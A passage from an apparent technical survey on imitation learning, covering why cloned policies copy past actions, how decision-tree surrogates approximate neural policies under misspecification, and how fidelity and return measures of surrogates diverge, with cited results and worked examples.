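Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that diffusion policies with access to past observations did not collapse, although earlier work suggested they would, partly because they predicted long sequences of actions. But the gap between held-out accuracy and performance remained. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code, so it had to track how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing this count. The network's accuracy on the count rose on held-out teacher recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the recordings contain too few different histories,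 especially histories with corrected mistakes, and that a better training objective cannot make up for this.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a network on about 5.5 million frames of a teacher flying a simulated quadrotor through forests. On held-out frames, the network's median error in the commanded velocity was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the network's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, compared with 0.01 for the camera image or the destination. The network was therefore repeating its last command and making almost no use of the camera's view of the forest.

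A network trained without the last command copied the measured velocity instead, and it also failed every mission. Further training on states the policy itself had reached, labelled by the teacher, raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions, but the new network still copied the last command on the teacher's frames. When Lee later withheld both inputs, the copying largely stopped, but the network fitted the teacher much less closely and flew no better. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little, but the contrast between 0.02 metres per second and no completed missions is too large to be an accident of training.

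### What the readable rule gets wrong

Copying that took a swap test to discover in a network is easy to see in a tree, but a reader may mistake it for an explanation, especially when the tree has high fidelity. The one-test driving tree appears to show that the teacher brakes because the light is on, when in fact the light is on because the teacher braked. An engineer who believed the rule would worry about a broken bulb rather than a dirty camera.

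Readable models of medical treatment have the same difficulty, with doctors as the teachers. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, fitted decision trees to treatment records and scored them by AUROC, where guessing gets 50% and perfect ranking of the options gets 100%.

| Condition | Tree given only the previous treatment | Tree given only the patient's current observations |
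|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 94.7% | 58.8% |
| Sepsis | 90.6% | 78.2% |
| Chronic lung disease | 95.0% | 74.7% |

Trees given only the previous treatment thus predicted the doctors' choices much better than trees given only the patient's present condition. Trees given both did only 1 to 1.5 percentage points better than those given the previous treatment alone. A closer analysis of the sepsis data found that models given only the previous treatment did worst early in treatment and for patients whose condition was changing quickly, which is when a description of the doctors' reasoning would be most useful. The effect also depends on how often doctors repeat their previous decision. For the decision to order a brain scan in suspected Alzheimer's disease, trees given only the previous decision and trees given only the patient's present condition scored about the same, barely above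 chance.

The previous drug, unlike the brake light, may be a real reason for the next prescription, because a doctor has no cause to change a treatment that works. Spencer and colleagues similarly point out that a controller often needs some dependence on past actions to keep its behaviour smooth. The rule "continue the current drug" could therefore reflect sound medical judgement, habit, or a correlation with something missing from the record, and the tree looks the same in each case.

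*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by fitting two trees instead of one. In the paper's arthritis data, the previous treatment dominated one side of an ordinary tree, which then repeated many of the same rules under each drug. The first of the two new trees predicts whether the doctor changes the treatment, and the second, fitted only to the records of changes, predicts the new treatment. Repeating the last treatment is never correct in those records, so the second tree has to rely on something other than copying it. The driving tree could be split in the same way, into a rule for when to switch the brake and a rule for what to do then.

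### Asking the teacher about altered states

A reader can see which features a tree uses, but recordings alone may not show whether the teacher uses them too. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each feature carried about the teacher's next action in one of their control tasks, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The two features the teacher used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the planted previous action carried 0.65. Once they took the preceding state and action into account, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, because the physics of the task determines each new state from the one before. A standard statistical test for causes would therefore have rejected all three, including the two the teacher used.

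If the teacher is a program, an analyst can experiment on it. She takes 500 recorded states from the driving example, switches only the brake light in each, and compares the teacher's actions before and after. If the action never changes, she removes the light from the tree's inputs and refits the tree, which must then use another test, such as the distance to the car ahead. She should repeat the check on whatever feature the new tree uses, as Lee's drone shows. If the teacher's action does change, the teacher relies on the light, perhaps because it is a network with the same confusion, and a faithful surrogate should keep the brake-light test.

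Altering one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If a teacher brakes when either of two cameras shows a pedestrian, it will still brake after the analyst edits the pedestrian out of one image, so she also has to edit both images together.

De Haan and colleagues automated a version of this. They trained one network that could act on any subset of the features, ran it with random subsets, and queried the teacher in the visited states where its actions varied most between subsets. They then kept the subset whose actions best matched the teacher's. On the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, this recovered the correct features with few queries. DAgger, which also queries the teacher about states the surrogate visits but does not search for causes, needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on the first task and tens of thousands on the second.

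The method depends on features that each describe one thing. When the researchers mixed the car's three inputs so that each number combined all three, the return after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. On the Atari games, querying the teacher did not work at all. Running the candidate policies and comparing their returns worked, but that requires access to the reward.

Even a successful query shows only how the teacher's action would change if someone set the state, which *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the causal question. How the surrogate would behave in a changed environment is a separate question.

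Some altered states also cannot occur. An analyst can set a car's speed to zero but keep two camera frames that show the road rushing past, and a network will still output an action. The network was not trained on such inputs, though, so that action may reveal little about how it drives. With a human teacher, the obstacle is practical, since nobody can put a driver into a real emergency to see what she does, or give a patient a different medical past.

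*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids such states by changing only the state in which an episode starts, which an experimenter can usually set. The method needs no further queries to the teacher. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, it never discards a feature that influences the teacher, although it may keep some that do not. They demonstrated it on cart-pole and a simulated reaching arm.

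## Why a simple model class makes the problem harder

Querying the teacher about altered states can show which features it uses, but a small tree with the right features may still be unable to copy it. Suppose a network balances a pole by pushing right whenever the pole's angle and angular velocity, suitably scaled, add up to more than zero, and left otherwise. On a chart of these two quantities, the border between pushing left and pushing right is a diagonal line. An ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold, so its borders can only be horizontal or vertical, and it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

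Suppose the states cover the chart evenly. A tree that cuts the angle into eight bands, with one threshold on angular velocity in each, disagrees with the network on 1/32 of the chart, or about 3%. This tree has 15 tests, the most that Craven and Shavlik allowed in their trees. Doubling the number of leaves halves the disagreement, so reducing it to 0.1% takes about 500 leaves, far too many for a person to understand.

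*Misspecification* means that no model in the permitted class reproduces the teacher exactly. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separate the error it causes from errors due to having too few recordings and errors due to a fitting algorithm that misses the best model in the class. More data or computation can reduce the last two, but misspecification error depends only on the teacher and the class. An analyst who limits a tree to 15 tests accepts some of this error in exchange for readability.

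### When the class contains the teacher

Without misspecification, behaviour cloning performs much better on long episodes than the T²ε bound suggests. Foster and colleagues prove this for cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. The surrogate assigns each action a probability, and the loss on each recorded step is log(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to the teacher's action.

The result rests on several assumptions. The teacher is deterministic, and the recordings are n independent, complete episodes. The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R. The class Π is finite, which simplifies the formula but is not essential, and above all it contains the teacher. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

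$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon T does not appear. In cart-pole, where R equals T, the possible loss therefore grows linearly with T. The policies must also be *stationary*, meaning that they apply the same rule at every step, or must at least share most of their parameters between steps. If every step has its own rule, log|Π| itself grows with T, and the growth is quadratic again. A tree that controls a whole episode is stationary, so it meets this condition.

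The proof is based on whole episodes instead of steps. Let q be the probability that the surrogate and the teacher disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whether the surrogate or the teacher is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. The loss is at most Rq, so a learner can keep the loss small by making q small, and it can estimate q from the teacher's recordings.

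Small trees illustrate why that is feasible. If each test can use one of cart-pole's four numbers and one of 100 thresholds, there are about 5 billion trees with three tests. Suppose the teacher's policy is one of them. The learner can then discard every tree that disagrees with the recordings even once and still have at least one left. A tree that departs from the teacher in 1% of episodes has less than a one in ten trillion chance of matching all 3,000 recordings, so probably no such tree among the 5 billion would be left. Foster and colleagues show that counting mismatches gives a similar guarantee in this case. The logarithmic loss works better when the fitting algorithm only comes close to the best policy, or when the teacher chooses some actions at random.

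Their experiments with Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game with nine possible actions, both fit the theory. On BeamRider, the gap between clone and teacher even shrank slightly as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. But each clone had the same network architecture as its teacher, which guaranteed that the model class contained the teacher. This guarantee is lost when the surrogate has to be simple enough to read.

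In a third task, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the correct order, and the gap did grow with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which must be more complex for longer sequences. A tree with a fixed number of leaves might match a teacher on the short version of such a task and fall behind on the long one.

### When the class does not contain the teacher

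If every tree disagrees with the recordings somewhere, the learner can no longer reject a tree for a single error and has to compare how many errors each tree makes. An error rate per step does not show how those errors are distributed across episodes. With 100 steps per episode, a 1% error rate could mean that one episode in a hundred is wrong at every step or that every episode contains one error.

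Foster and colleagues show that the RTε bound applies again to cloning that counts mismatches, even with unlimited data. Here ε is now the rate at which the best permitted policy disagrees with the teacher on the teacher's states. For the 15-test tree, with 3% disagreement and T = 100, the bound is three times the largest possible return R, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to a tenth of R requires ε = 0.1%, and therefore the 500-leaf tree.

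The logarithmic loss can avoid this factor of T if one measures misspecification more strictly. But if each leaf of a tree names a single action, the stricter measure is infinite if the tree ever gets an action wrong. When it is wrong, the tree gives the teacher's action a probability of zero, so its logarithmic loss is infinite too. Storing probabilities in the leaves, such as "left 90%, right 10%", can avoid this.

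Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close a learner can get to the best policy in a misspecified class. Their main example is a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The text is the state and the next token is the action, so training by next-token prediction is a form of behaviour cloning. They measure the distance between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes the policies produce,

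$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \int\left(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\right)^2$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no episodes in common. For a deterministic teacher, it equals, up to a constant factor, the share q of episodes in which the surrogate departs from the teacher. The *approximation factor* is the number C_apx in the guarantee

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \;\le\; C_{\text{apx}}\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

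With a factor of 1, the learner does as well as the best policy in the class, given enough data, but with a factor of 100 it may end up a hundred times as far from the teacher as that policy is.

Cloning with the logarithmic loss has a factor that grows at least linearly with the horizon. One of Rohatgi and colleagues' proofs uses only two candidate policies. In a numerical version of it, episodes last 100 steps. Policy A matches the teacher except in one type of episode, 0.1% of the total, where it chooses every action by tossing a coin. Policy B matches the teacher except in another type, 7% of the total, where it gets the first action wrong with probability 0.2.

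A departs from the teacher in 0.1% of episodes and B in 1.4%, so A is the much better copy. But A's logarithmic loss accumulates over all 100 coin tosses in each rare episode, for a total of 100 × log 2 ≈ 69, which averages 0.069 over all episodes. B's loss is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 in each episode where it might err, which averages 0.016. Cloning therefore selects B, although B departs from the teacher in 14 times as many episodes. If episodes were twice as long, A's loss would double, although A would depart from the teacher no more often. Cloning would then select B even if the episodes where B might err were twice as common, in which case B would depart from the teacher in 28 times as many episodes as A.

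The problem also arises with losses other than the logarithmic loss. Counting wrong actions still favours B, because A makes about 50 of them in each rare episode. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a linear lower bound for every method that chooses the rule for each step using only the teacher's rules up to that step and the rules it has already chosen. This includes minimising any sum of separate losses for each step, if each step has its own rule. The bound holds even if the learner knows the teacher's policy completely.

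Suppose a driving policy has two steps. Every permitted rule for step 1 is wrong on either all morning drives or all evening drives, and every permitted rule for step 2 is wrong on evening drives. The best policy makes both errors in the evening, so the morning drives have none. A learner that chooses the rule for step 1 before considering step 2 has no basis for choosing the one that is wrong in the evening.

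A learner can avoid the growth by judging whole episodes. Rohatgi and colleagues use a statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares each candidate with every other candidate. For each recorded episode, it multiplies the probabilities that each of the two candidates gave to the teacher's actions, then turns the ratio of the two products into a score between −1 and 1. A single episode therefore changes the total by at most 1, however many wrong steps it contains. In the two-policy example this method selects A, and in general its approximation factor is a constant that does not depend on T.

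The method's drawback is the computation it requires. Comparing 20 fitted trees in pairs is easy, and Rohatgi and colleagues use the method this way to choose among a few policies that cloning has already produced. Searching all 5 billion three-test trees in pairs is impractical, and there is no general shortcut for large classes. For a simple family of models, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each token's probability, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can keep the factor from growing as some power of T. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, and it does not rule out a factor such as √T. They also give an algorithm for two-token models that divides an episode into blocks of K steps. It achieves a factor of about T/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

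A surrogate's teacher is usually a program, though, so its exact action probabilities may be available. Rohatgi and colleagues' hardness proof does not cover a learner that has access to these probabilities. Mixing a small amount of the teacher's action probabilities into the surrogate's during fitting also removes the infinite losses, although the factor still grows roughly in proportion to T.

### Three regimes

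The effect of misspecification also depends on whether the teacher's recordings cover the states the surrogate will reach. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes on this basis, assuming unlimited data to isolate the effects of misspecification and coverage.

| Regime | Does the class contain the teacher? | Does the teacher visit the surrogate's states? | Most that cloning can lose |
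|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Nothing, in the limit |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of Tκuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | T²ε |

Here u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher then takes over, and κ is the largest ratio between how often the surrogate visits a state and how often the teacher does. An error rate of ε on the states the teacher visits can therefore become at most κε on the states the surrogate visits.

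The two-state version of cart-pole fits the Goldilocks regime if the permitted model class cannot express the correct push for a tilted pole. The pole is tilted about 9% of the time under the teacher and about 90% under the surrogate, so κ is about 10. With u = 1 and T = 100, the bound is 100 × 10 × 0.09 = 90 points, close to the actual loss of about 81.

In this regime, the recordings contain the states that matter, but too few examples of them. Spencer and colleagues show that an analyst with a simulator can measure how often the surrogate visits each state and weight the recorded examples accordingly, without querying the teacher again. In the hard regime, the recordings lack those states, so reweighting cannot help and the learner needs repeated access to the teacher.

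Common benchmarks seem to fall in the easy regime. From 25 recorded episodes, Spencer and colleagues' clones earned the full 500 points on cart-pole, 3,258 against the teacher's 3,554 on a hopping robot, and 5,349 against 5,496 on Walker2d. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show how errors compound in practice, and speculate that many real problems belong in the Goldilocks regime. Good results from cloned networks on such benchmarks are weak evidence that small trees would also do well, because restricting the model class can move the same task out of the easy regime.

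A skilled, deterministic teacher may well make this the hard case, because it may never visit some of the states that a coarse tree reaches. But a teacher is much easier to query repeatedly when it is a program than when it is a driver or a doctor.

### Which mistakes are costly

A surrogate that cannot avoid mistakes should make the least harmful ones. The teacher's recordings are not enough to identify these, because they contain what the teacher did and not what would have followed a different action. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a misspecified learner therefore has to interact with the environment. They describe two ways copying can go wrong. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole as a person would but lack the sense of touch to insert it.

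An invented example puts numbers on this. A traveller at a junction earns 100 for reaching a goal and pays 1 for each step. A narrow bridge leads to the goal in 10 steps, and a wide, safe road takes 20. The teacher never falls, so it crosses the bridge and earns 90. The surrogate is a tree too coarse to keep its balance perfectly. On the bridge it falls with probability 0.05 at each step, which ends the episode. Its expected return there is

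$$100\times 0.95^{10} - \sum_{k=0}^{9}0.95^{k} \;\approx\; 59.9 - 8.0 \;\approx\; 52$$

On the road it would earn 80.

Training by imitation still favors the bridge. If each fall comes from one wrong action, the tree that takes the bridge agrees with the teacher on 95% of the teacher's steps. A version that takes the road also disagrees at the junction in every episode, which lowers its agreement to 85.5%. More recordings would not change this ranking, because the teacher never takes the road. Comparing whole episodes would not change it either, because the bridge tree reproduces the teacher's entire path about 60% of the time and the road tree never does.

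The teacher's Q-values at the junction also favour the bridge, at 90 compared with 80 for the road, but they apply only if the teacher does the crossing. If the surrogate is in control after the junction, the value is 52 for the bridge and 80 for the road. An analyst can learn this only by running the surrogate or by calculating its return from a model of the environment.

The surrogate on the bridge earns 38 points less than the teacher. It loses 10 of these because its tree is too coarse to earn more than 80 by either route, and the other 28 because it imitates the teacher's choice of route. The bridge becomes the better choice only when the chance of a fall drops below about 1.1% per step. If errors shrank with tree size as they did for the diagonal border, a 5% error rate would correspond to 10 leaves, and the surrogate would need about 46 leaves for the bridge to be the better route.

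Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested a comparable case with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the teacher's route. They compared learners that practised from different starting points. One began at the maze's entrance, another at states from the teacher's recordings, and a third at states visited by a policy the robot could carry out. Only the third solved the blocked maze. The comparison favoured it because its starting points came from the best policy available to the robot, which an analyst would not normally have. Still, the result shows that practice in the teacher's states can be wasted if the learner cannot reach them.

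Interaction does not always make the problem tractable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues for a misspecified class of up to 2ᵀ policies, where T is the number of steps. In the worst case, a learner needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the class, even if it can query the teacher's Q-value for any action in any state. With 30 steps, that could be about a billion queries.

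To avoid this, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that, whatever the reward function and the current policy, some policy in the class achieves nearly as much one-step improvement in the teacher's states as the best unrestricted choice of actions. If the average shortfall is at most a constant, their algorithm's misspecification error grows only linearly with T. But the shortfall can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. They also acknowledge that their condition does not account for whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes, and the bridge is dangerous because mistakes there are hard to recover from.

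### From these theorems to trees

None of these results is specific to decision trees, and some of their assumptions fit trees badly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, but a mixture of two small trees is generally not a small tree. Their guarantee also applies to an average over all the policies the algorithm produces as it runs, so an analyst who wants one readable tree would have to pick one of them, without the same guarantee.

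Rohatgi and colleagues' general lower bound uses a separate rule for each step, while a surrogate tree normally applies one rule throughout. In their construction, the best policy is also only 2⁻ᵀ from the teacher, so even T times that distance is negligible in a long episode. The two-policy example is closer to a surrogate tree because it allows larger errors and does not need a separate rule for each step, but its numbers were chosen to make cloning fail.

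The bounds also compare a learned policy with the best one in its class, but they don't show how good that best policy is. For trees, this depends on how the teacher's borders between actions line up with the features. A tree needs many tests to approximate a diagonal border, but one extra feature, the sum of angle and angular velocity, would let it copy the border exactly with a single test. Bastani and colleagues' two-leaf tree for cart-pole earned the maximum reward without an added feature. A small class also needs fewer recordings to find a policy close to its best, because log|Π| is smaller.

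A surrogate also does not have to act in every state. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that may stop partway through an episode, in environments whose dynamics can change after training. The algorithm runs one policy that fits the recordings, compares it at each step with a few others that fit equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. Twenty comparison policies are enough to limit the share of recorded episodes on which it stops too late to 5%, regardless of episode length or the size of the policy class. When no policy fits the recordings exactly, Goel and colleagues penalise disagreement with them instead of forbidding it, and prove that the guarantees then weaken gradually.

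An analyst could adapt this method by letting a tree act while several equally faithful trees agree with it, and returning control to the network when they disagree. Goel and colleagues count only the costs incurred before the policy stops, so the method is better suited to cases where stopping is safe, such as a car that can pull over, than to cases where it isn't, such as a traveller halfway across the bridge.

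## What it means for a surrogate to match a policy

When a tree is too small to copy its teacher everywhere, whether a given difference between them is a fault depends on what the tree is for. Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant who would have repaid. A tree that approves her is more accurate but less faithful to the network than a tree that refuses her. Writing about classifiers in 2004, Zhou called this the *fidelity-accuracy dilemma* and argued that analysts should use only the measure that suits their goal. Analysts who want good rules, and use the network only to help find them, should judge the rules by accuracy, while those who want to understand the network should judge them by fidelity.

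For a classifier, a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy differ by at most the teacher's error rate. The surrogate can be wrong only where it disagrees with the teacher or where the teacher is wrong too, so its error rate is at most its disagreement rate plus the teacher's error rate. Wherever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. On the heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik's network was wrong in 15.5% of cases, and their trees' fidelity and accuracy were 12.3 percentage points apart.

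That gap can still be large enough to mislead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. The measure of fit was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. For a network f and a surrogate g, fidelity is then

$$\lambda(f) = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

On a set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78, so it would have been the better choice for anyone who wanted a linear formula for predicting costs. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lay in the part of its behaviour that a linear model cannot copy, but this is probably incomplete. If the surrogate's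 deviations from the network had been unrelated to the network's errors, the surrogate's R² would have been about 0.8, so the deviations must have tended to make those errors worse.

Eshbaugh then trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the poorest and richest tenths as well. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.289 in the poorest tenth and about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth. Despite this similar fidelity, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth.

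Eshbaugh produced this shift by choosing unusual test homes. A policy's surrogate produces a shift of its own as soon as it takes control.

### Six measures for a policy

Bewley extended Zhou's argument to agents in 2020. A policy has neither a recorded correct action for each state nor a fixed set of inputs, so accuracy and fidelity each split into several measures. In the formulas below, π is the surrogate, π* is the teacher, and d is the state distribution of the policy in its superscript.

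Teacher-state fidelity and surrogate-state fidelity differ only in whose states they count:

$$F_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)], \qquad F_{\text{surrogate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)]$$

Teacher-state fidelity measures how well the tree predicts the teacher's actions in normal operation. It is easy to compute because the recordings already exist. To measure surrogate-state fidelity, which is how often the tree, once in control, does what the teacher would have done in its place, an analyst has to run the tree and query the teacher about the states the tree reaches.

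She can also pick the states herself. For a chosen set of states *I*,

$$F_{I} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{s\in I}\mathbf{1}[\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)]$$

The set of states used to compare a surrogate with a policy might contain those where a wrong action does the most harm, or those relevant to one question, such as how a car behaves near pedestrians. The score measures the match only on those states, so a favorable choice of states can give a poor surrogate a good score.

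The counterpart of accuracy is the return, and an analyst can also compare the surrogate's return with the teacher's:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad \Delta J = \left|J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\right|$$

A surrogate's return measures how well it performs the task, and the difference between its return and the teacher's measures how closely their performance matches. Two policies with the same return can still behave differently. For example, two driving policies might each crash in 5% of episodes, one in fog and the other at roundabouts, so neither would help anyone predict the other's crashes.

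The most demanding measure compares everything the two policies do. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of steps on which a policy is in state s and takes action a. The distance between the two distributions is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\left|\rho^{\pi}(s,a)-\rho^{\pi^*}(s,a)\right|$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. (Bewley uses a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.) It answers the question of whether someone watching both policies would see the same behaviour. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the returns differ by at most T × D, which is the nearest thing a policy has to the classifier's guarantee. The guarantee is weak if single rewards can be very large. Suppose a surrogate matches its teacher except that in 1% of episodes it crashes on the last of 100 steps. The distance is only 0.0001, but if a crash costs 10,000 points, the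 surrogate loses 100 points per episode on average.

Three invented surrogates show how far these measures can differ. Two control the two-state cart-pole, where actions matter only when the pole is tilted, and earn a point for each step, out of 100, on which the pole is balanced. The third drives a car for 100 steps and earns a point for each step on the road. Its teacher steers round a bend at the first step and then accelerates along a straight. The surrogate misses the bend, lands in a ditch and accelerates there in vain, as the teacher would in the same position. The chosen states are the tilted pole for the cart-pole and the bend for the car.

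| Surrogate | Teacher-state fidelity | Surrogate-state fidelity | Fidelity on chosen states | Return (teacher's return) | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the wrong way whenever the pole is tilted | 91% | 10% | 0% | 10 (91) | 0.90 |
| Differs from the teacher only when the pole is balanced | 9% | 9% | 100% | 91 (91) | 0.91 |
| Misses the bend | 99% | 99% | 0% | 1 (100) | 1.00 |

The car's surrogate scores 99% on both of the usual fidelity measures but gets almost no return, while the surrogate with harmless differences scores 9% on both and gets as high a return as its teacher. The useless pole controller scores slightly better on the distance than the perfect one. Bewley notes that a distance of zero would prove a match, since only the teacher's own policy achieves it. But a small tree usually cannot reach zero, and above zero, a smaller distance does not necessarily mean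 higher fidelity or a higher return.

Bewley complains that researchers often train a surrogate for one of these measures and then evaluate it on another. Sometimes the evaluation fits none of them. For example, Nageshrao and colleagues compared a car-following controller with its surrogate by plotting both policies' actions over time. Once the two cars' trajectories diverge, the controllers are responding to different situations, so similar actions at the same moment are not evidence of similar policies.

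### Early experiments, 2019 and 2020

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, fitted trees to two hand-written programs that drive in a traffic simulator by choosing among five levels of acceleration. One program was itself a tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other included a feedback controller that no finite tree can reproduce. They grew a very large tree for each program from 125,000 recorded decisions, pruned it in stages, and then used trees of several sizes to drive.

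According to Bewley's later summary, the largest trees had over 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The 99.9% can only refer to copies of the simpler program, because accuracy on the other one levelled off at around 97.5%. The original paper, which counts both collisions and traffic grinding to a halt as failures, reports only that medium-sized trees appear to fail less often than the largest ones. Bewley and colleagues were not sure why, but suggested that a tree with fewer leaves may change its acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

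Over 100 episodes, all but the most heavily pruned trees averaged only one or two failures when copying the simpler program and three or four when copying the other. With so few failures, a twofold difference could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that the last few percentage points of test accuracy did not make the trees safer, but weak evidence that they made them more dangerous. Larger differences in accuracy did matter, as trees without information about junctions were less accurate and failed badly as drivers.

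The second experiment in Bewley's argument used a version of the video game Mario. In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) copied a game-playing network with *soft* trees. Each test in a soft tree combines all the inputs and outputs a probability of going right or left, instead of comparing one input with a threshold. Bewley reports that as the trees grew, their reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and that adding a seventh level doubled the tree's size without improving its reward.

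Bewley takes this to illustrate the difference between optimising fidelity and optimising return. Agreement rates for the two depths would make the illustration clearer. If agreement also stopped rising at six levels, then the two measures moved together, and the trees may have been unable to copy the network any better.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did put several measures side by side. Their main task was MountainCar, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step costs a point until the car reaches the top, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The teacher, a network with 1,419 adjustable numbers, averaged −154. The researchers fitted ordinary and soft trees with two to nine levels to recordings of the network, then measured three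 things:

- the return over 100 normal episodes;
- agreement with the network over a 100 × 100 grid of positions and speeds, which is fidelity on chosen states, with every part of the grid counting equally;
- the error in the value function, for which they ran the tree and the network from each of 400 grid states and compared the returns.

For ordinary trees, agreement rose with every added level, and trees with seven or more levels matched or slightly beat the network's return. The value error, however, rose slightly with depth. For soft trees, both agreement and return were best at five levels. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that agreement predicted return better than the value error did. Unlike Bewley's examples, this result counts in favour of fidelity.

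The result is surprising because only the value error takes the consequences of actions into account. A likely reason is the choice of starting states. Normal episodes begin with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley, whereas the 400 test states include some with the car moving fast high on the slopes. Dahlin and colleagues explain a similar mismatch on cart-pole the same way: the grid extended almost to the limits of the track, but every real episode started near the centre. Agreement over a grid has the same weakness, though it had little effect on MountainCar.

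Another experiment used a racing game in which the controller, a network, sees only the screen. Kernel-machine surrogates that agreed with the network on up to about 60% of held-out frames were useless as drivers, while trees that agreed on over 99% drove as well as the network. But each track always had the same starting point, and the recorded frames were split at random into training and held-out sets, so a held-out frame was usually almost identical to some training frame. High agreement was therefore easy to achieve, and a tree that drives well on the tracks it has seen may not drive well on a new one.

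### Two recent papers on the same games

More recent work reports both agreement and return, but does not always make clear what the agreement score covers. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, built surrogates for networks that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. They trained a network for each game with each of three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. Part of each network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, which the surrogates take as inputs.

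The method first estimates how much each of the 16 numbers contributed to the network's action in each recorded state. It then uses these estimates to find one state near the border between each pair of actions, and records the network's action there. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which make 36 pairs, and RoadRunner has 18, which make 153. The surrogates (a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression) therefore summarize only 36 or 153 states, although the recordings cover 1,000 episodes.

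Qian and Zhao report fidelity as an average over 100 episodes but do not say whether the surrogate or the teacher was in control, so the score could be teacher-state or surrogate-state fidelity. In the two-state cart-pole, that choice can change the score from 91% to 10%. In their results, surrogates with higher fidelity did not always earn higher returns relative to their teachers. One logistic regression agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man teacher 82.9% of the time but played badly. A RoadRunner tree earned more than its teacher despite agreeing with it only 54.7% of the time.

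Those two surrogates imitated different teachers in different games, so *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It uses ordinary behaviour cloning, fitting its surrogates to every state the teacher visited in 1,000 episodes. It defines fidelity in the same way, again without specifying whose states it counts, though the teacher's states are the natural reading. It adds LunarLander, in which the policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it softly.

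| LunarLander teacher | Tree's return | Logistic regression's return | Linear regression's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

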